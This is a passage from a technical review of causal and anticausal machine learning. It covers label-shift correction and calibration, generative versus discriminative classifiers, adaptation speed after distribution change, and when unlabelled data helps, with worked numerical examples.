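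The two rates are estimated from limited held-out data, so errors in them also matter. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify even slight errors in it. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error is proportional to 1/σ², where σ measures how far the matrix is from being singular. The bound also grows with the size of the shift, so they recommend collecting equal numbers of examples from each class when possible. They replace negative estimates with zero and suggest correcting a classifier only after a test has found a shift, since a noisy correction can harm a classifier that was working well.

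A later variant, regularised learning under label shifts, reduces the noise by penalising estimates far from "no change". This helps when data are scarce and the shift is small, but it can pull the estimate in the wrong direction when the shift is large.

### Averaging over possible priors

Expectation-maximisation and matrix inversion each produce a single estimate of the new P(Y), and the reweighting then ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. Storkey proposed a Bayesian alternative in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. It places a prior on the new P(Y), updates it using the unlabelled features, and averages the predictions over the posterior.

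Suppose that every prevalence between 0 and 100% is equally plausible before we see the features of patients A to D. Given their features, the posterior mean prevalence is 34%, compared with the maximum-likelihood estimate of 8.9%. Patient A's probability of disease becomes 59%, compared with 80% from the uncorrected classifier and 28% from expectation-maximisation. Averaging over prevalences corrects the classifier less than expectation-maximisation does because four patients hardly rule out any prevalence. With thousands of patients, the two methods would nearly agree.

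Storkey's version models P(X|Y) explicitly, which Lipton and colleagues consider a drawback for high-dimensional data. However, the idea does not require such a model. The figures for patients A to D use only the outputs of a calibrated direct predictor, because the probability of the features under each candidate prior is again the product given above. The choice of starting distribution matters more than whether P(X|Y) is modelled. For example, a hospital that knows its prevalence has never exceeded 20% should not treat 90% as equally plausible.

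### Why calibration decides which estimator wins

Alexandari and colleagues compared these estimators on image classification tasks, using neural networks and simulated label shift. In most tests they drew random class proportions for the test set and measured the squared error in the estimated ratios P′(y)/P(y). The table shows each estimator's median error, multiplied by 1,000, for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The shift was extreme, with a few classes typically making up most of the test images. Each estimator had 8,000 held-out images and 8,000 test images.

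| Calibration of the network | Expectation-maximisation | Confusion matrix | Regularised confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling with class biases | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

Temperature scaling, the most common way to calibrate a neural network, divides the network's scores by one number chosen on held-out data, which makes an overconfident network less confident. It barely helped expectation-maximisation, because it cannot correct a network that systematically favours certain classes. Adding a constant for each class corrects this bias, and doing so reduced the error to about a thirty-sixth of the uncalibrated figure. Calibration hardly changed the results of the confusion-matrix methods, since they already measure the network's biases on held-out data.

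Calibration also improved the final predictions. In a test on photographs of the retina, Alexandari and colleagues reduced the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%. Expectation-maximisation then improved the network's accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points without calibration and by about 4.6 points after calibration with class biases. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the regularised confusion matrix did slightly better than expectation-maximisation when the shift was mild and data were plentiful.

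Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explained this pattern in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. They proved that expectation-maximisation converges to the true label distribution if the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible and its class probabilities are jointly calibrated. Calibrating each class separately is not enough. They also showed that the confusion-matrix method is roughly maximum likelihood with a very coarse calibration, which treats all images with the same predicted label alike, whether the network gave that label a probability of 51% or 99%. In their experiments, maximum likelihood with a finer calibration reduced the squared error by a factor of two to ten, depending on the shift.

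Expectation-maximisation can misestimate the new label distribution if the classifier is not calibrated. Suppose a classifier is right for 80% of the people in each of two equally common classes, but always assigns 95% probability to its prediction. If the share of the positive class falls to 20%, the classifier will predict it for 32% of people. Expectation-maximisation treats the 95% as correct and estimates a share of (0.32 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 30%. If the classifier had assigned 80%, the estimate would have been (0.32 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 20%, which is correct. Garg and colleagues proved that, for classifiers of this type, the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift, so overconfidence can go unnoticed until the label distribution changes.

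### Newer estimators

Recent methods mostly modify expectation-maximisation. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, add imaginary counts to each class before averaging. Adding one imaginary patient with the disease and one without to patients A to D would change the first estimate from 0.35 to (1.4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.40. Hu and Barria adjust both the imaginary counts and the estimate at every step. Unlike Storkey's average, their method ends with a single prior.

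Hu and Barria tested the new method on CIFAR-100 with unbalanced training data, whereas earlier comparisons had mostly used balanced training sets. In one test, the rarest training class had about a tenth as many images as the most common one. The test set was even more unbalanced, and its classes had a different order of frequency. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated label distributions, which is zero for a perfect estimate, was 0.190 for expectation-maximisation, 0.145 for the confusion matrix and 0.079 for the new method. But the better estimate did not improve the predictions. After reweighting, the classifier's accuracy was 63.4% with expectation-maximisation and 63.3% with each of the other two methods.

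A bad enough estimate does make them worse. When the rarest training class had a fiftieth as many images as the most common one, and the test set was equally unbalanced, the confusion matrix gave a divergence of 2.264 and an accuracy of 45.1%, compared with 0.339 and 52.9% for expectation-maximisation. With a slightly less unbalanced test set, the confusion-matrix divergence fell to 0.646. One would expect this instability from a nearly singular matrix.

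Zhang and colleagues' method, LEIP, first counts the labels that the classifier predicts most confidently. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least certain, reweights each one with the label distribution counted so far, and adds its most probable label to the count. With class-bias calibration and 2,500 held-out images, LEIP's squared error on CIFAR-10 was 0.57 thousandths under a moderate shift, against 1.23 for expectation-maximisation and 1.47 for the regularised confusion matrix. Without calibration, both LEIP and expectation-maximisation were much worse than the confusion matrix under the most extreme shift.

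LEIP depends on an accurate classifier in a way that expectation-maximisation does not. If ten patients each have a 30% risk of a disease, three should have it on average, but counting the most probable label for each adds no cases. LEIP's advantage on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, which contain few such ambiguous cases, might not carry over to medical data, which may contain many.

Zhang and colleagues also question whether the correction is worth making. Under extreme shift, reweighting slightly increased accuracy but considerably reduced the share of each class that the classifier recognises, averaged over classes (average recall). Under milder shifts, accuracy did not change significantly. They conclude that current ways of adapting a classifier to a new prior do not reliably improve it.

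But Bayes' rule largely explains the loss of recall. As with the blood marker's new threshold, reweighting reduces total errors but misses more cases from the classes that have become rare. Average recall weights every class equally, however rare, so someone who cares about it should choose decision thresholds accordingly. They would still need the reweighted probabilities to tell patients their actual risk.

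Label distributions may also change continuously, as in an epidemic. A hospital could estimate its current prevalence from the last thousand patients or the last hundred. Lipton and colleagues point out that the longer window gives a less noisy but more outdated estimate. Hu and Barria's online version, which updates its estimate after every new case, involves the same trade-off. In the first of the two CIFAR-100 tests, its divergence was 0.108, worse than the 0.079 of their batch method but better than ordinary expectation-maximisation.

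### Speech recognition

Speech recognition uses the same correction for a label with a practically unlimited number of values. The label is the sequence of words that someone intends to say, and it causes the features, a sound recording. Older recognisers worked this way long before Schölkopf and colleagues recommended the approach in 2012. They combined an acoustic model of P(sound | words) with a language model, which assigns a probability P(words) to any sequence of words. Engineers could adapt them to a new subject by replacing the language model.

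Many modern recognisers are direct predictors instead. A single neural network outputs P(words | sound), and it absorbs the word frequencies of its training transcripts in the process. Engineers can still replace these frequencies with the reweighting identity, which in logarithms becomes

new score = log P(words | sound) − log P(words) + log P′(words)

Here P is the word distribution that the recogniser learned in training, and P′ is a language model for the new setting. The new scores do not need to sum to one, because the recogniser only has to find the highest-scoring sequence.

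Suppose that a recogniser trained on general conversation is used to transcribe dictation in an orthopaedic clinic, where a recording could contain either "humerus" or "humorous". In this invented example, "humorous" was 100 times as common as "humerus" in similar sentences in the training transcripts. The recogniser gives odds of 50 to 1 for "humorous", so the sound favours "humerus" by a factor of two. In the clinic's notes, "humerus" is 20 times as common as "humorous". Dividing out the old word distribution and multiplying in the new one gives odds of 40 to 1 for "humerus". If the engineers only multiplied in the new distribution, they would count both, and the odds would still favour "humorous" by 2.5 to 1.

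The new distribution is easy to learn because the clinic has plenty of written notes, even if it has no recordings. Schölkopf and colleagues call this having additional labels without features, the reverse of the hospital's situation, where the X-rays had no labels. The old distribution is harder to obtain, since nobody can list the frequency of every possible sentence. The density-ratio method approximates it with a separate language model trained on the same transcripts as the recogniser. Another approach estimates the recogniser's internal language model by running the network without any information from the audio. Neither estimate is exact, so engineers usually multiply the two language-model terms by weights that they tune on sample recordings.

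The correction also accounts only for changes in which words the clinic's doctors use. If they mumble into poor microphones, P(sound | words) has changed too, and a new language model cannot fully make up for that.

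## Which direction takes fewer examples to learn and to adapt

When only P(Y) changes, reweighting a calibrated direct predictor works as well as modelling P(X|Y). Modelling P(X|Y) could still be worthwhile if it needed fewer training examples, or fewer new examples to adapt after a change. It could also be a bad choice if its error stayed higher than a direct predictor's regardless of the amount of data.

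Most studies of how many training examples a model needs, and of its final error, compare generative classifiers with direct predictors without considering the direction of causation. Studies of adaptation instead compare models that follow the causal factorisation with models that reverse it.

### When the model of P(X|Y) is correct

In 1975 Bradley Efron compared a generative and a direct method in a setting where both reach the best possible rule given enough examples. The features in each of two classes follow a normal distribution, with different means but the same variances and correlations. Linear discriminant analysis, the generative method, estimates these quantities and applies Bayes' rule. Logistic regression fits the posterior odds directly, which works because their logarithm is linear in the features, as it was for the blood marker.

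For both discriminant analysis and logistic regression, the error above the unavoidable minimum is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. Efron found that logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as efficient as discriminant analysis, so it needs 1.5 to 2 times as many examples to reach the same error. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, extended the comparison to the support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between the classes without estimating probabilities. It was two fifths to two thirds as efficient as discriminant analysis when the minimum error was between 4% and 10%. However, a variant of the support vector machine with a smoother loss function was more efficient than logistic regression, so efficiency does not simply increase with how much of the distribution a method models.

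The generative method needs fewer examples here even though it estimates more parameters. With ten features, discriminant analysis estimates 76 (20 means, 55 variances and covariances, and one class proportion), while logistic regression estimates 11. But if the features are normally distributed, every patient helps to locate the mean of their class. In logistic regression, patients whose features already make the label obvious have little effect on the fit.

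### When the model is wrong

In practice, nobody knows the exact form of P(X|Y). *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, whose independence assumption is often false.

For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word occurs in an email, naive Bayes and logistic regression both add up one weight per feature and compare the total with a threshold. Logistic regression can therefore represent any rule that naive Bayes can learn. With unlimited data it finds the best rule of this form, at least if it minimises classification errors directly, as Ng and Jordan assume. Naive Bayes finds the rule that would be right if the features were independent, so its error with unlimited data is at least as high as logistic regression's.

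If two words always occur together and each is three times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, the second word adds no evidence to the first. With prior odds of spam of 1 to 5, a message containing both words has posterior odds of 3 to 5, so it is probably legitimate. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, calculates odds of 9 to 5 and classifies the message as spam. More training data will not correct this error, but logistic regression can avoid it by giving each word half the weight that naive Bayes does.

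However, naive Bayes may approach its final error after far fewer examples. Logistic regression fits all its weights jointly, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Naive Bayes estimates each probability separately, by counting. Extra features do not make any single estimate worse, but they add more estimates and so more chances that one is badly wrong. The chance of a large error in any one estimate falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a few more examples make up for many more features.

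Suppose we want every estimated probability to be within 0.1 of the truth, with 95% confidence. The standard bound gives about 450 examples per class for 100 features and about 680 for 10,000, so multiplying the number of features by 100 increases the number of examples by only about half.

Naive Bayes can predict inaccurately even when its estimates are accurate, because it adds up one term per feature and the small errors accumulate. Ng and Jordan therefore also assume that a fixed share of the features carries information about the label, and that the features are not too strongly dependent. The total is then usually so far from the threshold that the accumulated errors don't push it across. Under these conditions, naive Bayes needs on the order of log n examples to approach its final error, where n is the number of features, while logistic regression needs on the order of n. The argument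 would not apply if only ten words out of 10,000 distinguished spam from legitimate mail.

Ng and Jordan concluded that naive Bayes can outperform logistic regression on small training sets but fall behind on large ones. Their tests on 15 standard datasets, averaged over 1,000 random splits of each, largely confirmed this. Logistic regression never caught up on a few datasets, but most of these were very small.

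Efron found a much smaller advantage for the generative method because his version estimates every correlation between features, which is impossible with fewer examples than features. Ignoring these correlations lets naive Bayes learn from fewer examples but raises its final error. In *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, Xue and Titterington ran further experiments and simulations and concluded that the two regimes "may not be so reliable".

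The independence assumption in Ng and Jordan's proof is more plausible when the label causes the features, though the proof doesn't require this. If a disease causes a rash and a cough through separate processes, the two symptoms are independent among people who have it. Two causes of the same label usually become dependent once we know the label. Among lung cancer patients, for example, those who never smoked are more likely to have breathed in asbestos, even if the two exposures are unrelated in the population. All else equal, naive Bayes should therefore have a lower final error in an anticausal task than in a causal one.

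### Vapnik's objection

Ng and Jordan quote the advice of Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, that one should "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". To tell cats from dogs in photographs, a model of P(X|Y) has to describe the sofas, the lawns and the lighting as well as the animals. A direct predictor can ignore everything that doesn't help to distinguish the two. If the generative model is too small to describe everything, it may capture the lawns well but miss details that help to tell the animals apart, such as the shape of their ears.

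One reply is that the mechanism can be simpler than its inverse. For the imprecise thermometer, one number, the maximum error of ½, describes P(X|Y) completely, while the best guess of the temperature as a function of the reading is a line with two bends. With little data, estimating that number and deriving the bends from it is easier than finding the bends by regression.

The independent-mechanisms assumption gives this reply some general support, since it implies that describing P(Y) and P(X|Y) separately takes no longer in total than describing P(X) and P(Y|X) separately. But a direct predictor never has to describe P(X), so Vapnik's objection concerns whether P(Y|X) alone is shorter to describe than P(X|Y) and P(Y) together, and the assumption does not determine which is shorter. His objection is therefore strongest for photographs and other features full of irrelevant detail, and weakest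 when the mechanism is simple and its form is known.

### Pretrained image models

A common way to use a large pretrained vision model is to keep it fixed, treat its internal activations as features, and train only a linear classifier on them. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked whether naive Bayes could replace the usual logistic regression as that classifier. They extended the comparison of how many examples each method needs, log n versus n, to any fixed number of classes. They also analysed the loss function used in practice to train logistic regression, dropping the unrealistic assumption that it minimises classification errors directly.

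They then tested seven pretrained models on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster in all 14 comparisons, but the two regimes appeared in only half of them. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns how fast each method approaches its own final error. If that error is high enough for naive Bayes, it can approach it quickly and still have the higher error at every training set size.

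The two regimes appeared mostly with models pretrained on images with labels or captions, and less often with models pretrained on images alone. Based on measurements from a handful of models, Zheng and colleagues conjecture that labelled pretraining produces features that separate the classes better and vary more within each class, both of which should help naive Bayes learn faster.

### Text classifiers of different sizes

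Naive Bayes and logistic regression are simple linear classifiers. In *Generative or Discriminative?* (June 2025), Kasa, Gupta and colleagues made the comparison with transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They trained five kinds of classifier at three model sizes on nine text datasets, including film reviews, news articles and tweets. They used training sets of 128 to 4,096 examples as well as the full data, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,835 training runs.

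The direct predictor was an encoder, which reads the whole text and outputs a probability for each label. The generative classifier in the strict sense was an autoregressive model, which predicts a text word by word after seeing its label. To classify a text, it calculates the text's probability under each label and picks the label that gives the highest. Kasa and colleagues describe this step without a prior, which amounts to treating all labels as equally common.

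Two other models learn to restore hidden words. A masked language model trains on texts with 15% of the words hidden, while a diffusion model trains on texts with anything from a few words to all of them hidden. Both classify a text by filling in a hidden label. Kasa and colleagues count them as generative because they learn about the text as well as the label, but neither uses Bayes' rule to predict the label.

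| Model size | Small training sets | Large training sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All near chance | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion best | Encoder overtakes diffusion |
| 12 layers | Autoregressive and diffusion beat the encoder | Masked language model best |

So the two regimes depend on the size of the model. A one-layer generative model hardly improved even with plenty of data, perhaps because it was too small to model language and labels at once, which would fit Vapnik's objection. With 12 layers, the generative models had their expected advantage on small training sets, and it shrank as the data grew. With full data, the masked language model did best, although under the classical theory the encoder should have. Kasa and colleagues suggest that learning to restore words helps the masked model find solutions that generalise better. This is a benefit of modelling the text, and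 does not show that P(X|Y) is a better target than P(Y|X).

The fifth classifier allows a cleaner comparison of the two directions because it is the same autoregressive model with the label placed after the text, so it learns P(X) and then P(Y|X). In the 6- and 12-layer versions, putting the label first, and so modelling P(X|Y), generally gave better and more consistent results on small training sets, but putting it last was better with full data.

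Kasa and colleagues trained every model from scratch. Most practitioners would start from a pretrained model, which has already learned much about language, so the advantage on small training sets may not carry over. The study also did not separate causal from anticausal tasks or test the models under distribution shift.

### Are causes harder to predict than effects?

All of these studies compare two ways of making the same prediction. Blöbaum, Washio and Shimizu (2016), in *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression*, asked instead whether predicting an effect from its cause is more accurate than predicting the cause from its effect. They assume that

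E = φ(C) + N

where the noise N is small and independent of the cause C, and φ is a smooth, strictly increasing function. There must be no hidden common cause. They also use a specific version of independent mechanisms, in which the slope of φ is unrelated to how common each value of C is. Finally, C runs from 0 to 1, and φ rises by at most 1 over that range.

Under these assumptions, they prove that using φ to predict the effect gives an expected squared error no larger than using its inverse to predict the cause. The first error is just the variance of the noise, Var(N). In the other direction, the slope matters. Where φ has a slope of ½, noise that moves the effect by 0.01 moves the inferred cause by 0.02. The expected squared error is therefore approximately

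Var(N) × the average of 1/slope²

The flat parts of φ increase this average more than the steep parts reduce it. Suppose C is uniformly distributed and φ has a slope of ½ over half of C's range and 1½ over the other half. The average slope is 1, but the average of 1/slope² is 2.2, so predicting the cause gives 2.2 times the squared error of predicting the effect. If φ is a straight line with a slope of 1, the two errors are equal.

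The theorem concerns the inverse of the true function, which is generally not the best predictor of the cause. In the thermometer example, if the true temperature is uniform between 0 and 1, guessing that it equals the reading x has a mean squared error of 0.083. The regression line x/2 + ¼ has an error of 0.042 because it also uses the distribution of temperatures. Blöbaum and colleagues still recommend fitting φ and inverting it, because the regression line does not reflect the true relationship.

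This recommendation helps when P(Y) changes. If temperatures move to the range between 1 and 2, guessing that the temperature equals the reading still has an error of 0.083, while the old regression line's error rises to 0.292. But using Bayes' rule with the new P(Y) brings the error back down to 0.042. Inverting φ is therefore reasonable when P(Y) is unknown, but it wastes useful information when P(Y) is known.

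Blöbaum and colleagues confirmed the theorem in simulations. They also fitted flexible curves separately in each direction, a case the theorem does not cover, and again found smaller errors when predicting the effect. For an exponential function with little noise, the root mean squared error was 0.0057 when predicting the effect and 0.0064 when predicting the cause.

Their test on 92 real pairs of causes and effects is less convincing. They fitted a power curve to predict the effect from the cause, inverted the same curve to predict the cause, and found a smaller error for the effect in 88 pairs. But this procedure favours whichever variable the curve was fitted to predict. For two variables with equal variance and a correlation of 0.7, a straight line fitted by least squares has about half the squared error of its inverse, whichever variable is the cause. The test would have been fairer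 if they had also fitted curves to predict the cause from the effect and inverted those.

Even if the asymmetry is common, it is little help in deciding how to model an anticausal task, because the task fixes which variable must be predicted. For example, a doctor who needs to know the disease cannot predict the symptoms instead.

### Adapting after a change

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, proposed that a model with the causal factorisation needs fewer examples to adapt to a new distribution. The clinic from the background section shows why. One model stores P(influenza) and the probability of fever with and without influenza. Another stores the reverse factorisation, P(fever) and the probability of influenza with and without fever. Both describe the old records perfectly. Then an epidemic raises the share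 of patients with influenza from 10% to 30%:

| Causal factorisation | Before | After | Reverse factorisation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(influenza) | 10% | 30% | P(fever) | 17% | 31% |
| P(fever given influenza) | 80% | 80% | P(influenza given fever) | 47% | 77% |
| P(fever given no influenza) | 10% | 10% | P(influenza given no fever) | 2% | 9% |

The first model has to relearn one number and the second three. More generally, if the cause and the effect each take N values, the counts are N − 1 and N² − 1, or 9 and 99 for N = 10. Bengio and colleagues prove that new examples do not, on average, change the parameters of an unchanged mechanism that the model has already learned correctly. They argue that a model with fewer parameters to relearn should need fewer examples.

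Bengio and colleagues compared how quickly causal and anticausal models adapt, using invented distributions over two variables with ten values each. In 10,000 runs, they changed only the distribution of the cause and let both models learn from new examples one at a time. The causal model typically adapted faster, with the largest gap in the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough data, the two models performed equally well. Bengio and colleagues noted that the advantage "would not have been as great" if the mechanism had changed.

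Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found the argument incomplete. The known guarantees for this kind of training depend on the squared distance between the old and new parameter values, not on how many parameters must change. A model might therefore have to change many parameters and still start close to their new values.

When the distribution of the cause changes, the causal model starts closer. Le Priol and colleagues prove that if both variables have K values, the squared distance for the reverse model is at least K times as large. This follows from the odds rule. In the epidemic, the odds of influenza rise by a factor of 3.9 overall, among people with fever, and among people without it. The causal model needs this change once, while the reverse model needs it for every value of the effect and also needs a new P(fever).

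When the mechanism changes, either model may adapt faster. Le Priol and colleagues first considered an extreme change, in which the effect gets a new distribution and no longer depends on the cause, as if the thermometer had broken and gave random readings. The causal model is then closer only if the effect's new distribution is near a particular point that depends on the old distributions. In one set of simulations with 20 values per variable, the reverse model adapted faster after most such changes. In another, where each cause led to only a few likely effects, neither model had a consistent advantage.

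A milder change affects the mechanism for only one value of the cause, as when a new strain of influenza causes fever less often while other illnesses stay the same. Simulations of this change showed no significant advantage for the causal model, and the two squared distances were similar in size. The parameter count had again predicted a K-fold advantage, because the causal model has to relearn only one row of its table. For anticausal tasks, the case for faster adaptation is therefore strong under label shift but weak under conditional shift.

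The causal model does not always adapt faster, even when results are averaged over both kinds of change. When Le Priol and colleagues combined equal numbers of changes to the cause and to the effect, the causal model adapted faster on average in the first set of simulations but not in the second.

Later studies have been somewhat more favourable to the causal model. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that the causal model adapted slightly faster than other modular models, overfitted less over repeated updates, and mostly changed the modules that the shift had affected. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a sensitive attribute, such as sex, to the two variables. If only the distribution of that attribute changes, both models start equally far from their targets. In the other cases studied, the causal model starts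 at least as close, although one of these results requires an extra condition.

These comparisons may also exaggerate the practical benefit under label shift, because they measure how quickly a model relearns the whole joint distribution, one parameter at a time. Someone who knows that only P(Y) has changed can reweight the old predictions instead. With ten labels, this takes nine new numbers, as many as the causal model has to relearn.

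## What unlabelled data adds in each direction

Labels often cost more to collect than features. A hospital may have a million X-rays but confirmed diagnoses for only a thousand of them. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on both the labelled and unlabelled examples, in the hope that the unlabelled ones improve its estimate of P(Y|X). These unlabelled examples come from the same population as the labelled ones, unlike those used to estimate a new label distribution.

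Schölkopf and colleagues predicted in 2012 that this should be pointless in causal tasks but can work in anticausal ones. Unlabelled features only provide information about P(X). In a causal task, P(X) is the distribution of the cause, so under the independent-mechanisms assumption it says nothing about P(Y|X). In an anticausal task, P(X) is a mixture of the feature distributions of the different labels:

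P(X) = Σ P(y) P(X|y), summing over all labels y

Learning more about P(X) therefore means learning more about P(Y) and P(X|Y), which together determine P(Y|X).

Modelling P(X|Y) may be worthwhile even when the population does not change, because a generative classifier can learn from unlabelled examples through the sum above. Direct predictors are usually trained to maximise the probability of the labels given the features, and an example without a label contributes nothing to that. But other training methods let direct predictors use unlabelled data too.

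### Two clusters and a few labels

Suppose half of a population has a disease, and a blood marker is normally distributed around a mean of 7 in people with the disease and 3 in people without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A histogram of 10,000 unlabelled readings would have two humps, which reveal both means and the share of people in each group. The histogram cannot show which hump represents people with the disease, but a single labelled reading would identify it with 97.7% probability. The best threshold is then 5, which misclassifies 2.3% of people. Without the unlabelled data, a threshold halfway between one labelled reading from each group would misclassify 5.1% on average.

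Now suppose the feature is a cause. People's exposure to a pollutant has the same two humps because some of them live near a factory, and anyone whose exposure exceeds a certain level falls ill. That level depends on human biology, regardless of where people live. It could be 4 or 8 as easily as 5, so ten thousand more exposure measurements would not help to find it.

Many semi-supervised methods assume that examples in the same cluster share a label (the cluster assumption), or that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few examples (low-density separation). Schölkopf and colleagues point out that these assumptions link P(X) to P(Y|X), and that there is no reason to expect such a link in a causal task if the mechanisms are independent.

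An anticausal task does not guarantee the link either. If the marker's means were only two standard deviations apart, the histogram would have a single hump. Someone who knew that both groups were normally distributed could still separate them in principle, but would need many more readings. And if the only feature is whether a patient has a fever, unlabelled patients reveal only the share with a fever, and many combinations of prevalence and symptom rates could produce that share.

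### The 2012 meta-analysis

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction on other researchers' published results. They sorted the datasets into three groups. A dataset was anticausal or confounded if at least one feature was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it. It was causal if the features mainly caused the label, and unclear if they could not decide.

| Datasets | Semi-supervised method | Anticausal or confounded | Causal |
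|---|---|---|---|
| 8 benchmark sets | 11 different methods | Helped on most | 1 set, no significant gain |
| 26 sets from the UCI repository | Self-training | Helped on several | 3 sets, no significant gain |
| 31 regression sets | Co-regularised least squares | 7 sets, error fell on all (p = 0.0156) | 9 sets, usually little gain (p = 0.6523) |

The comparison on the benchmark sets is the weakest because the semi-supervised methods there were not extensions of the ordinary classifiers they were compared with. They also had access to the test inputs during training, which might help in either direction. Self-training allows a cleaner comparison. It trains an ordinary classifier, uses it to label some of the unlabelled examples, and retrains it on the enlarged set, so without unlabelled examples it is identical to the ordinary classifier.

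The regression p-value of 0.0156 is 2/2⁷, the smallest that this two-sided test can give for seven datasets. It means that all seven improved, but it doesn't measure by how much.

The evidence on causal tasks comes from only 13 datasets, and a p-value of 0.6523 does not show that unlabelled data had no effect. If all nine causal regression sets had improved, the p-value would have been 0.004, so the gains were less consistent than in the anticausal group. But the tests could easily have missed a small or occasional gain. Schölkopf and colleagues also did not test whether the gains differed between the two groups, as the prediction implies they should.

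They called their sorting of the classification datasets subjective and their meta-analysis preliminary. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen later wrote more confidently that the meta-analysis had "corroborated this prediction". The prediction is also hard to refute with anticausal datasets, since it is only that unlabelled data may help there.

### Gains in language tasks

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger meta-analysis of language tasks. It sorts tasks by how people created the data. If someone produced one item in response to another, the item they responded to is the cause. Summarisation, parsing and information extraction are therefore causal, because a person reads a text and then writes the summary or annotation that the model must predict. Classifying the sentiment of reviews is anticausal, because the reviewer's opinion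 came before the text. Some tasks, such as question answering, can be either. Predicting the answer is anticausal in a dataset where annotators wrote questions to fit a chosen passage, but causal in another where the questions came first, from search queries.

| | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain from semi-supervised learning | 0.04 (55 results) | 1.70 (50 results) | 0.011 |
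| Average gain from domain adaptation | 5.18 (22 results) | 1.26 (11 results) | 0.023 |

This analysis compares the two groups directly, unlike the 2012 one, and the gains from semi-supervised learning differ between them as predicted. The average gain for causal tasks is close to zero, although with a standard deviation of 4.23 the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.1 to +1.2.

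However, most of the causal tasks require a structured output, such as a summary or a parse tree, while the typical anticausal tasks only require a choice among a few labels. Unlabelled text might be more useful for choosing labels, whatever the causal direction. The 105 results also come from only about nine types of task, so they are not independent, and the p-value is probably too small. Jin and colleagues also warn of selection bias and of unequal research effort across tasks.

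The domain-adaptation results are harder to interpret. Researchers took a model trained on plentiful labelled data from one domain, such as news, and adapted it with a few labelled examples from another. Jin and colleagues expected larger gains in causal tasks, since P(Y|X) should carry over to the new domain. But they measured the gain over the unadapted model. If P(Y|X) carries over, that model may already do well and have less room to improve than in an anticausal task, where P(Y|X) may have changed. So the assumption of independent mechanisms does not clearly imply which group should gain more.

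Jin and colleagues also controlled the causal direction in an experiment. They encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet. Applying this cipher twice restores the original, so encrypting and decrypting are equally hard. They then made one side the effect by adding noise to it, such as by hiding, moving or inserting words. They measured performance with the BLEU score, which rates overlap with the correct text from 0 to 100. Unlabelled data raised the score by 1.84 and 4.05 points when the model predicted the effect, and by 38 points in both cases when it predicted the cause.

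This gap is far larger than in the published results, perhaps because the training method resembled the anticausal task. The model learned from unlabelled text by restoring deliberately corrupted sentences, and the anticausal task was to recover clean text from noisy text.

### Which order is shorter to describe?

Jin and colleagues also tested the independent-mechanisms assumption on language data. If the assumption holds, describing the cause and then the effect given the cause should take no more bits than the reverse order. The length of the shortest possible description is not computable, so they approximated it by training a neural network on a growing part of the data and counting the bits needed to encode the next part with it.

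They used translated sentences whose original language they knew. In five of six datasets, the description was shorter when it started with the original. For Spanish translations of English sentences, for example, it took 2,080 kilobits starting with the English and 2,427 starting with the Spanish. Five or more out of six would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

The data include translations in both directions for each pair of languages, which helps to separate the effect of causation from that of the languages. For English and Spanish, and for Spanish and French, the description was shorter when it started with the original, whichever language that was in. For English and French, it was shorter when it started with English, even when the English was the translation. Jin and colleagues suggest that this exception could be due to the small dataset or to grammar that the languages share.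 The results suggest that the assumption holds approximately for translation, but they provide little evidence about other language tasks.

### A case where the prediction is provable

In *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2015) proved the prediction for a simple relation without noise. The cause and the effect both range from 0 to 1, and the effect is a strictly increasing function of the cause. They gave both variables the same range because a difference in range, such as that between a text and a label, could be mistaken for an effect of causation.

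Independence here means zero correlation between the slope of the function from cause to effect and the density of the cause. Effects then cluster where the function is flat, which is where its inverse is steep. The density of the effects therefore contains information about the inverse, which is the function an anticausal task has to learn.

Suppose the causes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the function has a slope of ½ over the lower half of that range and 1½ over the upper half. The lower half of the causes then produces effects between 0 and ¼, so half of all the unlabelled effects lie below ¼. This suggests the correct answer, that an effect of ¼ came from a cause of ½. Someone who knows only the function's two endpoints might draw a straight line between them and guess a cause of ¼.

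The answer is exact here only because the causes are spread evenly. In general, we cannot tell how much of the crowding comes from the function and how much from P(Y). Janzing and Schölkopf therefore correct the straight-line guess only partially, with a strength s. Let f be the function from features to label, f′ its slope, and p the density of the features. If the true label becomes known after each guess, the sum of the (weighted) squared errors over an endless series of guesses is

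Var(f′) − 2s Cov(f′, p) + s² Var(p)

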